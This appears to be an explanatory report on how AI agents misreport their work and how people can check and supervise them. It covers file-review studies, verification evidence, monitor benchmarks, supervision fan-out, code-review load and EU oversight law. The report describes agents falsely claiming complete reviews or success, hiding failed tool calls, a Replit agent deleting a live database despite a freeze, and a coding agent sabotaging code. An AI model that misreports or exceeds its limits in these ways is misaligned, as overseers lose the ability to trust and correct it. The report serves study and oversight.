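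*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on feasible tasks. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and explain what the review had covered. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle. The researchers then checked each agent's tool calls to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

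Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68 per cent). They admitted the gap in only 20 per cent of these incomplete reviews, falsely claimed to have covered everything in 53 per cent, and didn't mention the gap in the remaining 28 per cent. Even if every agent that read all the files had said so, only 47 per cent of the claims of full coverage would have been true.

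The agents differed in how they misled users. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 10 per cent of its incomplete reviews and left out the gap in 66 per cent. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews, and it made this claim whenever it left a gap unmentioned. Users can check an explicit claim against the log, but they have no claim to check when a report only omits the gap.

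These false claims also hid errors in the work. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. The study covers only file reviews, which agents may be unusually likely to cut short, and it relied on a model to categorize the reports.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and reported on their work. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent said that code worked or that it had verified it, but the final version had never run. A user with little time should therefore check claims of success and can usually trust admissions of failure.

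Pressure can make false reports more likely. *DecepEval* (2026) describes a security task in which an agent recognized that it couldn't reach a resource and hadn't completed the required verification. Its instructions urged it to proceed and report success, and its final report conflicted with what it had found. An instruction such as "I need this confirmed by five" might have a similar but milder effect, though the study doesn't test that.

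### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes a conscientious professional as honest about what they did and didn't do, how confident they are in their conclusions, and any mistakes they made. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in September 2025, models should limit the unintended side effects of their actions, tell users about those effects honestly, and express uncertainty where it matters.

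Newer models from both companies still fall short of this. In Smyth and colleagues' study, when a review was incomplete, the report misled the user in 59 to 83 per cent of cases for the three Claude models and 90 to 96 per cent for the three GPT-5.6 models. The companies acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false claims of completion in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and warns in the one for Opus 5 that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it gives work to, without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

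Training may encourage such claims. Guo and colleagues suggest that models learn to give answers that look helpful and complete, even when a tool fails. Yang and colleagues point out that correct code or a finished task is easier to reward than a faithful report. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how software would respond to an agent. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model but did not make the predictions more accurate.

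Some evidence suggests that training can also reduce the problem. When the file to download didn't exist, GPT-5 reported the failure every time. It still often created a substitute file, but labelled it as synthetic. Guo and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's measures against deception. But when the download tool was missing, GPT-5 concealed the failure in 73 per cent of tasks. Nobody tested the same model with and without the training, so other differences between models could explain the result.

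Users can ask an agent to be honest. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problems promptly, concealment fell from 64 to 25 per cent in one model, from 83 to 50 per cent in another and from 78 to 30 per cent in the third. Adding two sentences to a request takes little effort and is worth doing, but users would still need to check anything important.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word

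The software around the model keeps a log of each tool call and its result, separate from the agent's description of its work. Smyth and colleagues used this kind of log to show that agents had never opened some of the files they claimed to have read. Outside systems and repeated checks can provide other evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tool log | That the agent ran a command, and what came back | That the action had the intended effect |
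| Receipt from another system | That the airline recorded a booking for certain dates | That those were the right dates |
| Tests | That the code works in the cases tested | That it works in other cases, or that the tests match the request |
| Re-reading the final state | What the file, calendar or database contains now | What else the agent changed along the way |
| A second model | Whether the report's claims agree with the record | Anything missing from the record |

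A log can show that a command finished, but *AgentSWE* notes that a completed entry doesn't prove the workspace ended up in the right state. A later step may have undone the change. A check can also go out of date. If an agent runs the tests, edits the code again and then reports that the tests passed, the log will match the report even though nobody has tested the final version.

Tests can also pass without testing what the user assumes. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent reported that it had verified the connection to an outside service because all four checks passed. But the checks had reused a stored response, and the agent hadn't contacted the service. A new entry in the service's records would have been better evidence.

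Looking at the final result is often the most direct check. The traveller can open the booking on the airline's website instead of reading the agent's account of it. She should do this herself rather than ask the agent to quote the page, because an agent that has made up a result can also make up a quotation.

The best-known example of why users should check the state directly involves Replit's software-building agent. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin wrote that it had deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent told him that the deletion couldn't be reversed, but he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it restored the data. The agent may simply have been mistaken, but if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up recoverable data. Agents' admissions of failure are usually reliable, but their claims that nothing can be done are still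 worth checking when the loss is large.

### Can a second model check the report?

A second model can judge actions before they run, as in Claude Code's auto mode. It can also compare each claim in a finished report with the log. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They instructed it to look for the kinds of false claims they had found in earlier sessions and to quote the evidence for each verdict.

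The checker scored 93 per cent on macro-F1 across 419 reports from real sessions. This measure counts both missed errors and false alarms, and weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, so a checker can't score well by approving everything. The same model scored about 80 per cent when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The result is promising, but the same team designed the checker and labelled the reports, so an independent test could give a lower figure.

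FaithDetector starts from the claims in the report. Omissions are harder for a second model to find, because it first has to identify which of the agent's many choices the user would care about. Sun and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with AgentMonBench, a set of 300 software tasks in three equal parts.

SpecGAP covers choices that the instructions don't settle. The researchers took complete descriptions of software projects and deleted 484 requirements, such as how to score an unanswered question in a quiz-like evaluation, but left the code unchanged. The model has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer specifies. An agent working from that description would have had to choose this behaviour itself.

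SilentSwap covers departures from the instructions. The researchers made five small changes to each project so that the code no longer did what the description said. One change, for example, replaced an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of meaning. For each of the 500 changes they kept, the project's existing tests still passed but a new test of the described behaviour failed.

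FeedbackTrace uses 100 real sessions from SWE-chat in which a user objected to something the agent did. The model receives the session up to just before the objection and has to name the decision the user should have been asked to confirm. In one session, the agent's cleanup code risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep.

### Organizing the evidence

Sun and colleagues also tested a way of organizing the record, which they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary software builds the graph, without a language model:

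1. It divides the material into pieces of evidence, such as a tool call with its result, and keeps a link to the source of each.
2. It groups pieces that belong to the same activity. For a session, a group contains what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied.
3. It collects related activities into larger units and links those that are connected.
4. It shows the model the parts relevant to the task, with the original text. For a session, it arranges the activities by task.

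The researchers compared the graph with the raw material for eight models: three versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. They used nine measures, three for each part of the benchmark. Scores were higher with the graph in 67 of the 72 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. The table shows one measure for each part, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. All scores run from 0 to 1.

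| Part | What the score measures | Raw material | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing requirements without raising false ones | 0.123–0.494 | 0.218–0.558 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the changed lines of code | 0.262–0.560 | 0.408–0.708 |
| FeedbackTrace | Naming the decision the user objected to | 0.258–0.513 | 0.280–0.518 |

GLM-5.3 had the best FeedbackTrace score, 0.518. The score is the average of grades from two other models, which gave each answer 1 if it fully matched the decision, 0.5 if it matched in part and 0 if it was wrong, so 0.518 doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 found 52 per cent of the decisions. The paper's counts of failures suggest that it fully identified the decision in 45 of the 100 sessions according to GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the same model, and in 34 according to the other judge.

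Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off and the rest with it set low, so they might do better at higher settings. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because the model was told that every session contained exactly one such decision.

Giving the models more of the record wouldn't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models on FeedbackTrace and found that the model had the necessary evidence every time but failed to recognize which decision mattered. This is understandable, since even a colleague reading the session might not know that the user wanted to keep the saved data.

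Even finding the evidence was harder in long sessions. Working from the raw record, three models on average cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 per cent of the shortest third of sessions, but in only 42 per cent of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

### How many alarms would be false?

A model that checks every session will also flag harmless ones. Sun and colleagues tested this with 50 sessions that contained a decision worth reporting and 50 that didn't. Using the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 per cent of the first group but also 84 per cent of the second.

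Suppose one session in ten contains a decision the user would want to know about. In 100 sessions, GLM-5.3 would raise about 20 alarms, of which five would be justified, and miss about five decisions. Luna would raise 85 alarms, of which nine would be justified, so the user might as well review every session herself. If checking an alarm takes two minutes and the user's time is worth €30 an hour, she would spend about €3.70 to find each justified alarm from GLM-5.3. That is worth paying if an unreported decision might delete her data, but not if it would only change the colour of a button.

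## Who checks the work when agents produce more than people can review?

Even with a good monitor, a person still has to check the alarms, and that person may now be running several agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly work this way. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at a time. They mostly started another agent to avoid waiting idly for the first. One developer, who ran five or six, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

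Agents also write faster than people can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for coding agents, compared with about five for an adult reader. Three agents working at once would produce text roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as their user could read it.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who studied robots had a similar problem. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can operate, a number they call fan-out:

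fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction effort + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction effort is roughly how long a person must spend on it before leaving it alone again. If an agent works for 20 minutes and the user then needs five minutes to check the result and assign the next task, the fan-out, or number of agents she can manage at once, is 20 ÷ 5 + 1, or 5. While she deals with one agent, the other four are working.

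| | Agent works alone | User's time per task | Fan-out | Tasks per hour at full fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 min | 5 min | 5 | 12 |
| Agent four times as fast | 5 min | 5 min | 2 | 12 |
| User twice as fast | 20 min | 2.5 min | 9 | 24 |

With a faster model, a user running only one agent completes 6 tasks an hour instead of 2.4. Once she has enough agents to keep her busy, a faster model doesn't increase her output. She can then finish more work only by spending less time on each task, and she spends most of that time checking the agents' work.

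The formula gives an upper limit. Olsen and Goodrich note that extra robots don't help when there aren't enough tasks or when the robots get in each other's way, as two agents editing the same file would. Each robot also takes more effort to manage as the number grows, because the operator has to remember what all of them are doing. If that extra effort raises the user's time per task from five minutes to seven, the fan-out falls to 3.9 and she completes 8.6 tasks an hour.

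Several agents may also need the same person at once, so some have to wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. If every question takes equally long to answer and the agents can do nothing else while they wait, the person should answer the most important question first.

A bigger problem is that she may not know when an agent needs her. A simple robot stops when it hits a tree, but an agent that has found the wrong conference dates keeps booking. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap, the further the real fan-out falls below the limit. The paper's experiment confirmed that the two most common formulas overestimate the real fan-out.

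The formula also leaves out the detection rate. A user who cut her five-minute checks to one minute would raise her fan-out from 5 to 21, no matter how many errors she missed.

Better software can help people keep track of their agents. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans parallel tasks, logs each session and shows which agent is waiting for an answer. In a test, 16 developers completed 63 per cent more short coding tasks in a given time with the tool, and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool helped them see which agents needed attention, but judging the agents' work is a separate problem.

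### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at the company, using data on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may account for only part of this rise. In the researchers' main estimate, using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. This estimate removes changes that affected the whole company in a given month.

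The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied on software to close the gap. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Applied to the growth in volume, these percentages give a rough picture of what happened:

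| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while silently approving roughly twice as many changes. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, because the reviewer may have read a good change and had nothing to add.

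The company's quality figures barely moved. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. The lower revert rate doesn't prove that quality held up, because people revert a defective change only if they notice the defect. If 4 per cent of changes are defective and people notice half of the defects, they revert 2 per cent of changes. If the defect rate doubles to 8 per cent and people notice only a quarter, they still revert 2 per cent.

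Developers can also repair a bad change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old or new defects. But in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The merge rate is weaker evidence because it depends on how strict reviewers are. Code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but they don't rule out a decline.

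The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit what developers could spend on it, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would. Human review seems to be limited elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line.

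### How much time is left after review?

Review can use up most of the time that AI saves. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, consider an expert who lets a model try a task once, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time she needs to review its work, and H is the time she would need to do the task by hand. The win rate, w, is how often experts rated the model's work above a human professional's. On average, the tasks took 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent, so the expected time is

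4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as an expert, but when the expert has to review that work and redo what isn't good enough, she finishes only 1.12 times as fast as she would alone. If she instead lets the model keep trying until its work is good enough, she finishes 1.39 times as fast. A single try saves time only if the model's win rate is higher than the time spent on generating and reviewing its work divided by the time she would take alone, which is about 28 per cent here. GPT-4o, an older model, had a win rate of 12.5 per cent, so a single try with it would have slowed her down.

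These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because work that loses to a professional's may still be usable. Other experts rated only about 29 per cent of GPT-5's losing work as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only 29 per cent of the work that didn't win, she would finish roughly 2.2 times as fast as she would by hand. But the formula assumes she recognizes every piece of bad work, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

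Newer models should win more often, which would leave the expert less work to redo but just as much to review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from the same 2025 measurements that even if every result were acceptable, the expert would finish only 3.56 times as fast. A perfect model that answered instantly would raise this to about 3.7. To gain more, she would have to review faster or leave some work unreviewed.

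Whether to skip reviews depends on how long the extra errors take to fix. Lijo calculates this for an earlier experiment in which management consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who had GPT-4 and brief training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner on average, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. Dividing 11.5 minutes by 0.245 gives about 47 minutes, so using the model was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less time than that to fix.

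### Ways to divide the checking

A user who doesn't have time for every worthwhile check should choose the ones that prevent the most loss per minute, even if that means skipping a check that satisfies the inequality. Suppose she has ten minutes. She could make one ten-minute check that would prevent €20 of loss on average, or two five-minute checks that would prevent €12 each. All three are worth making if her time is worth €30 an hour, but she should make the two short ones because together they would prevent €24.

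Organizations can divide the work in several ways, and each invites a different kind of failure.

| Method | What people check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By risk | Actions that could do the most harm | An action looks harmless but isn't |
| Random sampling | A few tasks picked by chance | Most individual errors get through |
| Automated review first | Whatever a model flags or can't decide | The reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent |
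| Results instead of steps | The finished work | The agent passes the test without reaching the goal, or causes damage elsewhere |

One approach is to have people review only the riskier actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how customers use Claude Code. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had built a filter that approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He now uses auto mode for his own code, but checks Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. These are Anthropic's own customer stories and give no error rates. The weakness of the method is that a harmless-looking step, such as reading a conference page, can determine what happens in a risky one.

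**Random sampling.** If a company checks 50 of 1,000 bookings at random, it has only a 5 per cent chance of picking any particular wrong one. Sampling is better for measuring how often an agent fails. Lijo uses the standard rule that after n checks without an error, a company can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. The traveller's check before payment stopped being worthwhile at an error rate of 1 in 870. To be 95 per cent confident that its agent's error rate is below that, a company would have to check about 2,600 bookings and find no errors. The checkers would have to be thorough, because any error they missed would count as a correct booking.

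Bodkin and colleagues propose spot-checking whether people understand the work, as well as spot-checking the work itself. In their comprehension audits, an independent auditor picks a piece of AI research and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If nobody can explain an important part, development that depends on it stops until someone can. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully if they might have to explain the work, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking.

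An AI can review agents' work first. It doesn't get tired, but it may check too little if told that errors are rare. Lijo asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check 40 short financial briefs with nine figures each, and planted a wrong figure in 12 of them. When told the true error rate of 30 per cent, the reviewer caught all 12. When told the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and missed nine of the 12. Adding an instruction to treat that rate as unverified only reduced the misses to seven.

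The instructions had also set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error. If the error rate had really been 3 per cent, checking everything wouldn't have been worthwhile, so the reviewer acted sensibly on false information. The lesson is to leave claims about the agent's reliability out of the reviewer's instructions, or to tell the reviewer to check everything regardless. The experiment was small and tested only one reviewing model.

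The reviewer may also overlook the same errors as the agent. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of errors get past both. If the second misses half of the errors that the first missed, 5 per cent do. Similar models may well make the same mistakes, but Lijo's experiment can't show how often, because all the wrong figures were planted. Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

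Companies already use models to review other models' work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said there was "really no choice" but to have another copy of GPT-6 Astra read the first one's output. A person who checks the work afterwards may not catch the remaining problems. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code.

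**Checking results instead of steps.** The Nuro engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. His team uses such overnight runs for tasks with a measurable goal, so people can judge the result without following seven hours of steps. This check is only as reliable as the measurement, because an agent can sometimes improve a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. It can also miss side effects, such as the agent signing the user up for an unwanted loyalty scheme.

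### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. That requirement would usually cover an agent that ranks CVs, but not normally one that books a trip or edits code.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarizes the requirement in Article 14. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment has moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for many systems, including those used in hiring. Some other high-risk systems have until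 2028.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, and knowing about automation bias doesn't make a person good at finding errors. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they knew about the evaluation. Laux and Ruschemeier add in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law unevenly divides responsibility for addressing the bias between the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that use them.

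### Who is responsible for an approval?

A cloud engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed checks every action by hand when an agent works on live systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Holding him responsible is reasonable in his case, because he understands the systems, chooses how closely to supervise and can refuse any action. It also gives him a reason to check the agent's work.

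The argument is much weaker for someone who can't judge what she is approving. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. Suppose a reviewer receives 40 code changes a day and needs 15 minutes to check each one properly. That is ten hours of work, so she can't have properly reviewed them all, even if she approved every one. If a defect gets through, blaming her won't prevent the next one. Her employer decided how many changes she would receive, and could reduce the number or hire more reviewers.

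Responsibility for an approval should therefore depend on whether the person had the knowledge, information and time to judge the action, and was free to refuse it. The Lisbon traveller can compare the dates with her calendar, so she bears some responsibility if she approves the wrong ones without looking. If the prompt said only "Confirm booking?", most of the responsibility belongs to the company that designed the prompt. Someone who turns off all checks to save time is responsible for that choice, even though she never approved the action that caused any damage.

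He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Products could support this by offering "I can't judge this" alongside "approve" and "refuse". If a user chose it, the action would go to someone who can judge it, or proceed on the responsibility of whoever decided it didn't need human review.
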